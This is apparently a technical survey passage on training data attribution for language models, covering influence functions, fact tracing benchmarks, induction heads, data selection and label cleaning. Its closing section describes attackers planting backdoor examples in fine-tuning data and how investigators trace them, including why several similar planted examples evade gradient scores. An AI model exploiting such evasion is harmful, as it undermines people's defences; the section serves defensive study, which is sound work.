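Each question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The main ranking ordered training sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct sentence and their influence on the incorrect one. Subtracting removes most of the influence that comes from the words the two sentences share.

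The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues compared gradient similarity, K-FAC and TrackStar. The table gives the best result among the three methods for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens of general text and 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

| Property | Correct example | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|
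| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars | up to 86% |
| Question word order | Which girls ran? | no more than 51% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | no more than 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | up to 30% |
| Facts, general text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | up to 26% |

K-FAC was the best method for all the grammatical properties, and TrackStar was the best for facts. But BM25, the word-matching formula, reached 100% on reflexives, which are easy for word matching because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun.

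Many of the other retrieved sentences were related to the property. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but connects "boy" with "his". For reflexives, K-FAC retrieved a larger share of true examples in models trained on less data. This fits the idea that models draw on less closely related examples as they grow, though each model was trained with only one random seed.

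Other sentences were retrieved because of how the method calculated scores. It scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 22% of the top ten results were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

The low figures for facts may also understate how well the methods work. In general text, 52 facts met the condition in the second step. But filtering lowered accuracy on the 601 facts by only 3.7 points, or about 22 facts, so about 30 others must have changed from wrong to right. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. Whatever the cause, changes in both directions suggest that some of the 52 facts were lost for reasons unrelated to the sentences that mention them, and the methods could not be expected to find those sentences.

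### What the test means for the earlier studies

The controlled test weakens arguments based on what is missing from the top of a ranking. The model needed sentences with reflexive pronouns to answer the reflexive questions, yet at least 70% of the top ten lacked one. The answer to a reasoning question could likewise be missing from the top 500 documents and still have helped the model. The absence of planning texts from the top results for the role-play queries is also weak evidence.

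Relevance is also a poor guide to what a model learned from a document. A top-ranked page that explains slopes may have taught the model the procedure, or it may share only part of what the query needs, like the sentence about the boy's knee. Ranking by the correct sentence alone did not reliably find the property for reflexives and words that need a negative, so the contrast with the incorrect sentence was necessary. Neither earlier study used such a contrast in its rankings, though the slope study's control questions served a similar purpose for the correlations.

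The comparison between facts and reasoning is more reliable, because a large difference between the two still needs an explanation even if the scores miss many sources for both kinds of question. The same applies to the change in the top-scoring sequences between small and large models, if the method works about equally well at every size.

Whether these results transfer is uncertain, because the controlled models were far smaller and the calculations differed. In a side test with 16 question pairs per property, Sindlinger and colleagues compared the technique they used, which compresses both query and training gradients, with an older one that compresses only the query gradients. The rank correlations between the two were only 0.20 to 0.75. The older technique found slightly fewer examples with the property, but never trailed the best result by more than 6 percentage points. The ranking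 can therefore depend heavily on the implementation, even when the overall success rate is similar.

### Tracing internal components to data

Attribution can also trace a part of the model, rather than an answer, back to training examples. One well-studied part is the *induction head*, an attention head (a component that carries information between positions in the text) that continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the head makes "B" more likely to come next.

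Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changed the influence formula in two ways to find the data behind such heads. They replaced the loss on a query with a function $f_{\text{probe}}$ that measures how well the head does its job, and used only the head's own parameters, $u$:

$$\mathcal{I}_u(k)=-\nabla_u f_{\text{probe}}^\top H_u^{-1}\nabla_u\ell(z_k).$$

They applied this to Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, and scored all the training data from the period when the heads formed. Then they retrained the models through that period. Removing the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads' formation, while repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had almost no effect.

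The samples changed when the induction heads developed, but the heads reached similar strength in the end. The heads continued to develop even when training skipped 95% of the samples for part of the period, so they don't depend on a small set of special documents. Many of the highest-scoring samples were repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents and meaningless strings of repeated letters.

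The team used a language model to describe the repetitive patterns in the smallest model's top samples and write programs that generated similar artificial text. Adding this text raised the induction heads' scores by about 10% to 16% in models of all four sizes.

The samples that strengthened induction heads also improved *in-context learning*, the model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next. Chen and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that the heads support that ability. But repetitive text could improve the heads and in-context learning separately, and they acknowledge that a hidden common cause is possible.

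In the retraining experiments, influence scores evidently identified groups of samples that affected the formation of induction heads. Grosse and colleagues had expected influence functions to miss this process because it requires several parts of a network to change together. The experiments don't show that individual scores were accurate, and the scores leave out indirect effects. An induction head relies on an earlier head that tracks the previous token, so data can help the induction head by training the earlier one. For OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the team only read the top-ranked samples, so the retraining evidence covers models only up to 160 million parameters.

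## Tracing facts to documents

*Fact tracing* is the task of finding the training documents from which a language model learned a fact, such as Marie Curie's birthplace, Warsaw. Anyone can read a document and check whether it contains the fact, but this doesn't show whether the model learned the fact from that document.

### Word search with BM25

BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with a query, and it never uses the model. The score of document $d$ for query $q$ is

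$$\sum_{w\in q}\mathrm{idf}(w)\,\frac{f_w\,(k_1+1)}{f_w+k_1\,(1-b+b\,|d|/L)},\qquad \mathrm{idf}(w)=\log\Big(1+\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\Big).$$

Here $f_w$ is the number of times word $w$ appears in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length, and $L$ is the average document length. The collection has $N$ documents, $n_w$ of which contain $w$, and rarer words get more weight. The constant $k_1$ limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and $b$ sets the penalty for long documents. Typical values are $k_1 = 1.5$ and $b = 0.75$.

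Suppose 5 documents in a collection of 1,000 contain "Curie", 20 contain "Warsaw" and 200 contain "born". The weights of these words are 5.20, 3.89 and 1.61. The table gives scores for the query "Curie born Warsaw".

| Document | Matching words | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note that Curie was born in Warsaw | Each word once | Average | 10.7 |
| Account of Curie's laboratory in Paris | "Curie" three times | Average | 8.7 |
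| Profile of a pianist born in Warsaw | "Warsaw" three times, "born" once | Average | 8.1 |
| History of physics that mentions Curie's birthplace | Each word once | Twice the average | 7.4 |
| Note that the discoverer of radium came from the Polish capital | None | Average | 0 |

The top-ranked document states the fact, but so do the two ranked lowest. BM25 works well when a document uses the same rare words as the query and fails when the document uses different ones.

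### The first benchmark

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built FTRACE, the first quantitative benchmark for fact tracing. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on about 1.56 million examples made from Wikipedia sentences, each with a name hidden. The test used facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterward. They used existing annotations to identify which sentences stated each fact.

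They scored each method by its *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR). If the first correct sentence is at rank $r$, the query scores $1/r$, and the MRR is the average over queries. BM25 reached 0.776. TracIn reached 0.486 with checkpoints from fine-tuning, and the best combination of gradients and hidden representations reached 0.677. Both had an easier task than BM25, because they ranked only a short list that always included the correct sentences.

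Akyürek and colleagues suspected *saturation*. mT5's pretraining data included Wikipedia, so the model may have nearly learned many of these facts before fine-tuning. If a sentence taught it little during fine-tuning, the gradients would contain little trace of that sentence. TracIn did better (0.624) with checkpoints from pretraining, which fits this explanation. However, the model had not yet been fine-tuned on the sentences at those checkpoints, so the higher score shows only that gradients can find related text, which may not be the text that taught the model.

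A second dataset used invented facts about invented entities. Each entity had several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", which reduced the overlap in wording. On this dataset, TracIn had an MRR of 1.00 and BM25 had 0.877, though TracIn again ranked only a short list.

### TrackStar

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, extended fact tracing to an entire pretraining dataset. Their method, TrackStar, turns each training passage and each query into a vector in five steps:

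1. Compute the gradient of the loss, using only the answer's tokens for a query and all tokens for a training passage.
2. Divide each entry by $\sqrt{V}$, where $V$ is the optimizer's running estimate of that entry's average square. This *optimizer correction* stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating.
3. Project the result to 65,536 numbers with a random matrix $P$, using the same two-sided shortcut as LoGra.
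4. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ is built from products of projected gradients and approximates the curvature. Both vectors get this factor, so their inner product contains $R^{-1}$, which plays the role of the inverse Hessian.
5. Divide the vector by its length, as cosine similarity does.

In symbols, the score of passage $k$ is

$$\frac{G(q)^\top G(z_k)}{\|G(q)\|\,\|G(z_k)\|},\qquad G(z)=R^{-1/2}P\,\frac{\nabla\ell(z;\theta)}{\sqrt V}.$$

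Chang and colleagues compute $R$ partly from the queries because queries such as "Carleton College is located in the following country" share a template. When they left the queries out, many top passages merely resembled the template.

For example, suppose each gradient has two numbers, the first reflecting the template and the second the fact, and $R$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The query is $(10,2)$, passage $A$ is $(20,0)$ and passage $B$ is $(1,2)$. Before the curvature correction, the cosines with the query are 0.98 for $A$ and 0.61 for $B$. The correction divides the first number of each gradient by 10, which changes the cosines to 0.45 for $A$ and 0.92 for $B$.

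### An experiment with 8 billion parameters

Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages containing 160 billion tokens. They scored every passage for each of 5,415 facts, without first narrowing the candidates by word search. The stored vectors took up 87 terabytes.

A separate language model judged whether the top passages stated the fact. The experiment also measured the *tail-patch* score, which is the change in the probability of the correct answer after the finished model takes one more training step on a retrieved passage. The last column of the table gives the average change for the top ten passages, in percentage points.

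| Method | MRR | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| General text embeddings | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages changed the model about two and a half times as much as training on BM25's. Both gradient baselines include the optimizer correction, so the table shows that most of TrackStar's advantage over the plain dot product came from dividing by length.

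The size of the search also mattered. In a related test on Wikipedia sentences, the team's version of TRAK had an MRR of 0.401 when it ranked each fact's correct sentences against about 300 others, but only 0.001 when it ranked them against all 19.6 million sentences.

### How both results can hold

A model can use several kinds of evidence to complete a factual statement. For "Disneyland is named after", TrackStar's top passage said that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, which may strengthen the pattern of places named after people. For the native language of the Dutch writer Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, whose name could help the model guess Addis Ababa. None of these passages states the answer as a fact about the person or place in question.

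For facts of moderate frequency, close to 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact and another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. Sindlinger and colleagues found similar partial matches in their smaller models. Some of the other passages were irrelevant, such as a podcast page retrieved for the question of where Cadillac was founded.

The model may also have little left to learn from passages that do state the fact. In the test on Wikipedia sentences, a training step on the annotated correct sentences raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar retrieved. Wording could also contribute, since Grosse and colleagues found that a sentence had much less influence when it gave the two halves of a fact in the opposite order from the query.

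The tail-patch test favors TrackStar because it measures the effect of one more step at the end of training, and TrackStar uses gradients from that same point. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, that passage may score low on both the test and TrackStar. The test also doesn't check whether training on a passage makes the same answer more likely for unrelated questions. One of TrackStar's top passages for the answer "English" repeated "only available in English" many times, and training on it might make the model answer "English" to any question about languages.

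Passages that stated the fact ranked higher in larger models and after more training. The passages that state a fact and those that influence its recall may therefore differ less in stronger models, although the difference was still large at 8 billion parameters.

### Exact matches in trillions of tokens

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches training data for exact wording instead of measuring influence. It is built for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this data includes 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

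OLMoTrace first finds every *maximal* span of the model's answer that appears word for word in the training data, meaning a span that isn't part of a longer match. A span can't start or end in the middle of a word or continue past the end of a sentence or line. Many such spans are ordinary phrases, so OLMoTrace multiplies the overall frequencies of each span's tokens and keeps the spans with the smallest products, which tend to be long and unusual. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 spans. It then retrieves up to ten passages for each span and ranks their documents by BM25.

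Reading trillions of tokens for each answer would take far too long, so the system uses a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted texts begin with "cat", "mat", "on", "sat", "the cat" and "the mat". To find the longest match for "the cat ran", we find where it would go in this list, between "sat on the mat" and "the cat sat on the mat". The longest match must be at the start of one of these two neighbors, so it is "the cat".

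Each lookup halves the remaining list at every step, so searching trillions of positions takes about 40 steps. OLMoTrace does one lookup starting from each token of the answer, running many in parallel. On 98 conversations, it averaged 4.46 seconds per answer using ordinary processors and fast disks.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the answer, or even as support for it. A sentence may appear in thousands of documents, and removing the ones shown from the training data might not change the answer. The model may also have learned the fact from a paraphrase that an exact search can't find. A matching phrase can also come from a document that denies the claim.

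Small changes in wording also break exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports tests of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method's, because each new name split the match into short pieces that many programs share.

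### Invented facts with a known source

We can't be sure where a model learned a real fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed much of this doubt in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* with a benchmark called CATT. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, on invented facts and varied one property of the data at a time.

In one task, the model learned 50 new functions, each of which always returned the same new symbol. Each document explained one function in a format such as a tutorial or a test file. The queries used a phrase that never appeared in these documents, "The output of $f_2(67)$ is". In the other task, the model learned rules for sorting objects, such as sending a suitcase with a red strap to the Birch queue. The queries described a new object, such as a valise, in different words.

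Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact, $N$, and measured the share of each fact's documents that ranked in the top $N$. They also added one-line distractors that copied the query's format but described a different function. The table gives this share for the function task.

| Method | $N=1$ | $N=10$ | $N=50$ | $N=50$, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
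| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Repetition hurt TRAK and EK-FAC most, while many other gradient methods did badly throughout. Compression caused part of TRAK's fall. When TRAK kept 126,976 numbers per gradient instead of 4,000, repetition lowered its score less, from 0.97 to 0.51. TrackStar ran without its optimizer correction or its adjustment for query templates, which may have lowered its scores.

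Changing $N$ also changed how often the model trained on each document. The number of training steps stayed about the same, so the model trained on each document 200 times when $N=1$ but only four times when $N=50$.

Each distractor ended with the same answer symbol as the function it imitated, so it may have made the model more likely to give that answer in the query's format. If so, a method that ranks distractors highly may be measuring influence correctly, even though CATT counts this as an error.

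### Why confident tokens lose their gradient

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the loss. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Language models train on the *cross-entropy* loss, $-\log p$. The alternative is the negative log-odds, based on the same logit as in TRAK. By the chain rule, their gradients are

$$\nabla(-\log p)=-\frac{\nabla p}{p},\qquad \nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)=-\frac{\nabla p}{p\,(1-p)}.$$

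The cross-entropy gradient is therefore $(1-p)$ times the log-odds gradient. The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 1.

The log-odds gradient does not shrink in this way. The derivative with respect to the correct token's logit is $-1$, and the derivatives with respect to the other logits are positive and sum to 1, so the norm of the gradient with respect to the logits is always between 1 and $\sqrt2$.

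Consider a document explaining that $f_2$ returns a certain symbol. After training, the model might predict the symbol with probability 0.999 and an arbitrary number in an example with probability 0.2. The factors $(1-p)$ are then 0.001 and 0.8, so relative to the symbol, cross-entropy gives the number 800 times as much weight as log-odds does. Saturation therefore also occurs within a single document, where the token that taught the fact almost disappears from the gradient because the model has learned it so well.

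Log-odds scores also no longer estimate the effect of another training step, because that step would follow the cross-entropy gradient. They may instead recover some of the document's influence from earlier in training, before the model became confident.

### Scoring the most important tokens

A document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so its attribution score can be divided among them. Most methods in CATT average these token scores, which hides evidence that occupies only a few words. Suppose a document has 240 tokens, of which ten score 1 and the rest score 0. Its average is 0.04. A distractor with 12 tokens, one of which scores 1, averages 0.08 and ranks higher. Averaging only the ten highest token scores gives the document 1 and the distractor 0.1.

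In one model with distractors, the gradient dot product found 1% of the correct documents. Using only the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, using log-odds instead of cross-entropy raised it to 35%, and making both changes raised it to 100%. Across the six methods that normally use cross-entropy and could use both changes, the average gain ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the dot product.

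The changes did not solve every case. On the sorting rules, EK-FAC improved from 0.19 to 0.55, while BM25 found every document. TrackStar reached only 0.13 on the function task with distractors. The best number of tokens also differed between tasks, and a user without known answers to check against has no obvious way to choose it.

### Removing the documents that state a fact

Yu and colleagues returned to FTRACE and retrained a small mT5 model after removing documents. They chose 50 facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. The annotations listed 11,522 examples that stated these facts, so each method removed that many. The table gives the resulting drop in accuracy on the 50 facts, in percentage points.

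| Examples removed | Share of annotated examples removed | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| TRAK, standard | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC, standard | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 |
| Gradient dot product, standard | 8% | 7 |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds | 17% | 22 |

Removing every example known to state the facts barely hurt the model. Removing the examples EK-FAC selected hurt it far more, though few of them were known to state the facts. Park and colleagues had found the same contrast between BM25 and TRAK. The model may have partly learned the facts in pretraining, or inferred them from related text. For example, a sentence saying that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu supports the answer "Hawaii" even if it isn't annotated as doing so.

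Removing the examples selected by log-odds also lowered accuracy by 8 to 15 points on other facts of the same kinds, so some of those examples taught the model how to answer a type of question rather than one particular fact. But accuracy on the 50 chosen facts fell about three times as much, so part of the effect was specific to those facts.

### Why benchmarks disagree about BM25

BM25 does well on CATT because the benchmark's queries and documents share unusual words, such as a function's name or "red strap". It does worse than gradient methods on the synthetic part of FTRACE, where the same entity has several names. Yu and colleagues note that it also does worse than gradient methods on DATE-LM. These benchmarks differ in their training data, queries and tasks, so the published results can't show which difference matters most.

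Benchmarks and retraining tests also count different documents as correct. A benchmark that rewards finding statements of a fact favors BM25. A retraining test rewards finding the examples the model depended on, and in FTRACE most of those did not state the fact.

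## Choosing and cleaning training data

Attribution usually traces something a trained model did back to its training data. Data selection uses similar scores to decide what a model should train on next. We pick a target task, estimate how much each candidate example would improve the model on it, and train on the highest-scoring examples. Data cleaning uses the scores to look for mislabeled examples and ones an attacker has planted.

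### LESS: selecting fine-tuning data

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, selected data for instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a language model to follow requests. The user supplies a few examples of the target skill, and the method then works in four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the candidates for four epochs, and save a checkpoint after each epoch.
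2. At each checkpoint, compute the direction in which the Adam optimizer would move the parameters after training on each candidate. Project this direction to 8,192 numbers and store it.
3. At the same checkpoints, compute the average loss gradient of the target examples and project it in the same way.
4. Score every candidate, keep the top 5% and fine-tune on them.

The score is TracIn's sum over checkpoints with two changes:

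$$\sum_c \eta_c \cos\big(\nabla f_q(\theta_c),\,\Gamma_k(\theta_c)\big),$$

where $\Gamma_k$ is Adam's update direction for candidate $k$. This direction depends on running averages of earlier gradients, which the first step supplies. The cosine corrects for the length of the text. An example's gradient is an average over its tokens, and averaging many vectors that point in different directions gives a short one. If token gradients were independent and equally long, the average over 100 tokens would be about a fifth as long as the average over 4. A dot product therefore favors short examples, and Xia and colleagues found that selecting by it produced markedly worse models.

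The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on exam questions (MMLU), questions in nine languages (TydiQA) and reasoning problems (BBH).

| Training data | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| 5% chosen by BM25 | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| 5% chosen by matching word sequences | 46.1 | 44.5 | 36.8 |
| 5% chosen by representation similarity | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| 5% chosen by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
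| All 270,000 examples | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

Across three models, LESS beat random selection by 0.6 to 3.7 points. It also beat training on all the data in five of nine comparisons, perhaps because some of the data hurt performance on the target task.

One case suggests why text similarity did worse. For a Bengali reading question, BM25 and representation similarity picked Bengali examples of other tasks, such as detecting hate speech. LESS picked an English example of the same kind of question.

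The first step is essential. With it, the average score was 49.3. When Xia and colleagues skipped it and used plain gradients from the original model, the average was 46.2, almost the same as for random selection (46.0).

The method computes a gradient for every candidate at four checkpoints, which took 48 hours on one Nvidia A100. Scoring therefore takes about as much computation as fine-tuning on the whole pool for four epochs. For Llama-2-7B, training on the whole pool gave an average score of 49.6, so a developer with a single target task would gain little by selecting data. The method makes more sense for a developer with many tasks, who can reuse the stored gradients for each new task in under a minute. Data chosen with Llama-2-7B also improved a larger model and a model from a different family.

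### DsDm: selecting pretraining data

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, applied linear datamodels to pretraining. If $\bar w_i$ is example $i$'s datamodel weight averaged over the target examples, the predicted loss for a subset $S$ is, apart from a constant,

$$\hat L(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\bar w_i.$$

The best subset of size $k$ under this formula consists of the $k$ examples with the lowest weights, so we can find it by sorting. Estimating the weights is harder. Engstrom and colleagues used TRAK with four 125-million-parameter models to estimate them for 217 million candidate chunks of web text, each 1,024 tokens long.

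The DsDm paper compared its method with two filters that look for text resembling a chosen source. One of them, a classifier, had helped select the training data for GPT-3. For single tasks, neither filter consistently beat random selection, while DsDm improved performance on all four tasks tested. The data DsDm chose often looked unhelpful. For a reading-comprehension task based on Wikipedia, it included a page of dictionary definitions and an advertisement containing a question.

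A second test aimed for broader ability, with reading comprehension, trivia and predicting the last word of a passage as the three target tasks. The classifier selected text similar to Wikipedia, books and popular web pages. Each figure in the table is an average of the published accuracies on three benchmarks in that category. The last column is for a larger model trained on random data with twice the computation.

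| Category | Random, 1.3B | Classifier, 1.3B | DsDm, 1.3B | Random, 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.8 | 55.8 | 54.4 | 56.4 |
| Language understanding | 61.2 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 27.1 | 27.6 | 33.0 | 29.3 |
| Symbolic problems | 9.0 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| World knowledge | 29.7 | 31.8 | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| All 15 benchmarks | 36.3 | 35.6 | 38.3 | 38.3 |

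The model trained on DsDm's selection matched the larger model on average, so Engstrom and colleagues describe the method as doubling the value of the training computation. But nearly all the gain was in reading comprehension and world knowledge, the categories closest to two of the three targets.

The doubling also leaves out the computation for scoring, which took about 1.2 billion forward and backward passes through a 125-million-parameter model. If we measure computation by parameters times tokens and assume the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, scoring took about 4.5 times as much computation as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Doubling the training computation instead would have added only the equivalent of one more run. For a single run, scoring would start to save computation at around 2.8 billion parameters, provided the doubling still held at that size. Engstrom and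 colleagues point out that scoring takes little computation relative to training a large model, and that later projects can reuse the stored gradients.

### GRASP: scoring whole subsets

LESS and DsDm score examples separately, so they can select redundant copies. Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, score a whole subset $T$ and subtract a penalty when its examples push the model in the same direction. In simplified form, the score is

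$$\hat U(T)=\sum_{i\in T}a_i-\lambda\,\Big\|\sum_{i\in T}\phi_i\Big\|^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the example's relevance to the target and $\phi_i$ is a short vector that summarizes its effect on the model. Suppose every example has relevance 1 and $\lambda=0.2$. Two duplicates with the vector $(1,0)$ score $2-0.2\times4=1.2$. Two different examples with the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ score $2-0.2\times2=1.6$.

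The full method splits the penalty into several parts and fits their weights on separate development tasks. It builds the vectors from the model's last layer, so scoring is fast. Preparing the data took 0.27 days, compared with 2.2 days for TracIn or TRAK.

Min and colleagues retrained a 50-million-parameter model on many subsets of a 10-billion-token pool. Averaged over five benchmarks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.361 for GRASP, 0.174 for TracIn, 0.118 for TRAK and 0.051 for BM25. Without its penalty terms, GRASP's correlation fell to 0.086. Some of those terms measure single examples rather than pairs, so the gain doesn't come entirely from modeling overlap. The penalty terms mattered most when the subsets were small. On a science benchmark, they raised the correlation from −0.292 to 0.516 when subsets kept 20% of the data, but made no difference when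 subsets kept 99%.

A better ranking of subsets led to only a small improvement in a larger model. Min and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 25 billion tokens of selected text. Selecting the text with GRASP instead of at random lowered the loss on new web text from 2.964 to 2.942 and raised accuracy on the science questions from 32.0% to 34.0%. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/256, so the test probably had 256 questions, which would make the difference in accuracy five questions.

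### Should attribution guide pretraining?

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that attribution should guide pretraining, but not by giving more weight to whatever data was most influential before. The value of new data depends on the model's current state, the rest of the training mixture and how much training remains. A page of simple sums may have helped a model learn to add, but once the model adds reliably, another such page teaches it little. A page of algebra may have contributed nothing early on and become useful later.

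One proposal is to use attribution to discover what useful documents have in common. A developer would look for a property shared by the influential documents, turn it into a filter that takes little compute, and test the filter on new text. Unlike a ranking of particular documents, the filter could be reused without computing new attribution scores.

The paper reports no new experiments. It argues partly from evidence that familiar signs of quality can mislead. For example, it cites studies in which models trained on unfiltered web text overtook models trained on a filtered subset, because the subset had to be repeated too many times. But this evidence also counts against selecting a small share of the data by influence, since any small subset has to be repeated sooner.

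The main objection is that simpler methods may work as well. A developer could test a few data mixtures directly, or filter text by how predictable a small model finds it. Matlin and colleagues accept this comparison as a fair test and say their position fails if filters derived from attribution don't beat such methods on new text with the same total computation, including that used to find the filter.

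None of the selection results above meets that standard. DsDm's comparison did not count the computation used for scoring, and it selected from the same text it had scored. GRASP scores text much faster but improved the larger model only slightly. The case for attribution is stronger when a developer will reuse the scores many times, or when text similarity is known to fail for the target task.

### Finding mislabeled examples

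A mislabeled example tends to have high self-influence, meaning that training on it greatly lowers the model's loss on that same example. If someone labels an ordinary photograph of a cat "dog", the model can learn that label only from that photograph, because the other cat photographs train it to predict "cat".

In logistic regression, the size of an example's self-influence is

$$(1-p_k)^2\;x_k^\top H^{-1}x_k,$$

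where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to the example's label. The first factor is large when the model disagrees with the label. The second is large when the input is unusual, because the rest of the data says little about how to classify it. A rare example with a correct label can therefore score as high as a mislabeled one, as these made-up numbers show.

| Training example | $p_k$ | $x_k^\top H^{-1}x_k$ | Self-influence | Loss |
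|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo, right label | 0.95 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary photo, wrong label | 0.10 | 1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| Unusual photo, right label | 0.60 | 6 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

Ranking examples by their loss is the simplest alternative, and here it puts the wrong label first. But the two examples would have the same loss if the model also gave the unusual photo's label a probability of 0.10. Both rankings become uninformative once a network has memorized every label, so checkpoints from earlier in training work better.

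Researchers usually test how well a method finds mislabeled examples by adding wrong labels on purpose. They check the examples from most to least suspicious and plot the share of wrong labels found against the share of examples checked, as Pruthi and colleagues did for TracIn. A related measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a method ranks a random mislabeled example as more suspicious than a random correct one, which is 50% for guessing.

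Min and colleagues compared several methods on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them mislabeled. They also used each method to choose images for training. KNN-Shapley in the table is the nearest-neighbor version of Shapley values and needs no gradients.

| Method | AUC for wrong labels | Accuracy, keeping 20% | Accuracy, keeping 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.9% | 50.9% | 74.5% |
| Datamodels | 54.3% | 47.6% | 74.1% |
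| TRAK | 55.4% | 29.9% | 65.0% |
| KNN-Shapley | 73.8% | 34.1% | 74.3% |
| Influence functions | 75.6% | 45.8% | 76.9% |
| In-Run Data Shapley, first-order | 80.3% | 55.6% | 75.5% |
| GRASP | 80.3% | 56.1% | 76.1% |

Influence functions found wrong labels only slightly better than nearest neighbors did, with an AUC 1.8 points higher. This gap is weak evidence that one method is better, because with 100 wrong labels among 1,000, the AUC of a random ranking varies by about three points from one draw to the next.

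A method that is good at finding mislabeled examples can still be bad at choosing training data. KNN-Shapley found wrong labels far better than chance, but a model trained on the 20% of images it rated highest performed much worse than one trained on a random 20%. One possible reason is that images surrounded by neighbors with the same label tend to be typical of their class, so a small selection of them lacks variety.

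The same problem makes it risky to delete every example with high self-influence, because this would also remove the rare images that Feldman and Zhang found models need. It is more useful to have a person check the ranked examples, correct the wrong labels and keep the rare ones.

### Tracing poisoned data

An attacker who can add examples to a training set may plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. The planted examples can look harmless, so they are hard to find in advance by searching the whole dataset. An investigator who has seen the model misbehave can use the bad output as a query and rank the training examples by their estimated contribution to it. The investigator then inspects the top-ranked examples, removes the planted ones and retrains the model to check that the behavior has gone.

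Attribution scores can miss examples that attackers plant in the training data. Attackers often plant several similar ones, so each can have a leave-one-out effect near zero. In fine-tuning tests by Li and colleagues, gradient-based methods often missed harmful examples that representation similarity found.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, avoid gradients altogether. Their system, CodeTracer, investigates programming assistants that have learned to suggest insecure code. It needs only the fine-tuning files and one reported bad suggestion:

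1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the suggestion and describes the security flaw in a structured summary. It also extracts the insecure piece of code.
2. A separate model turns that code, and every function in the fine-tuning files, into vectors. Each file's score is the similarity of its closest function, so a long file can't hide a short insecure passage. The system keeps the 500 highest-scoring files.
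3. The language model compares each of these files with the summary and judges whether it contains the same unsafe behavior.

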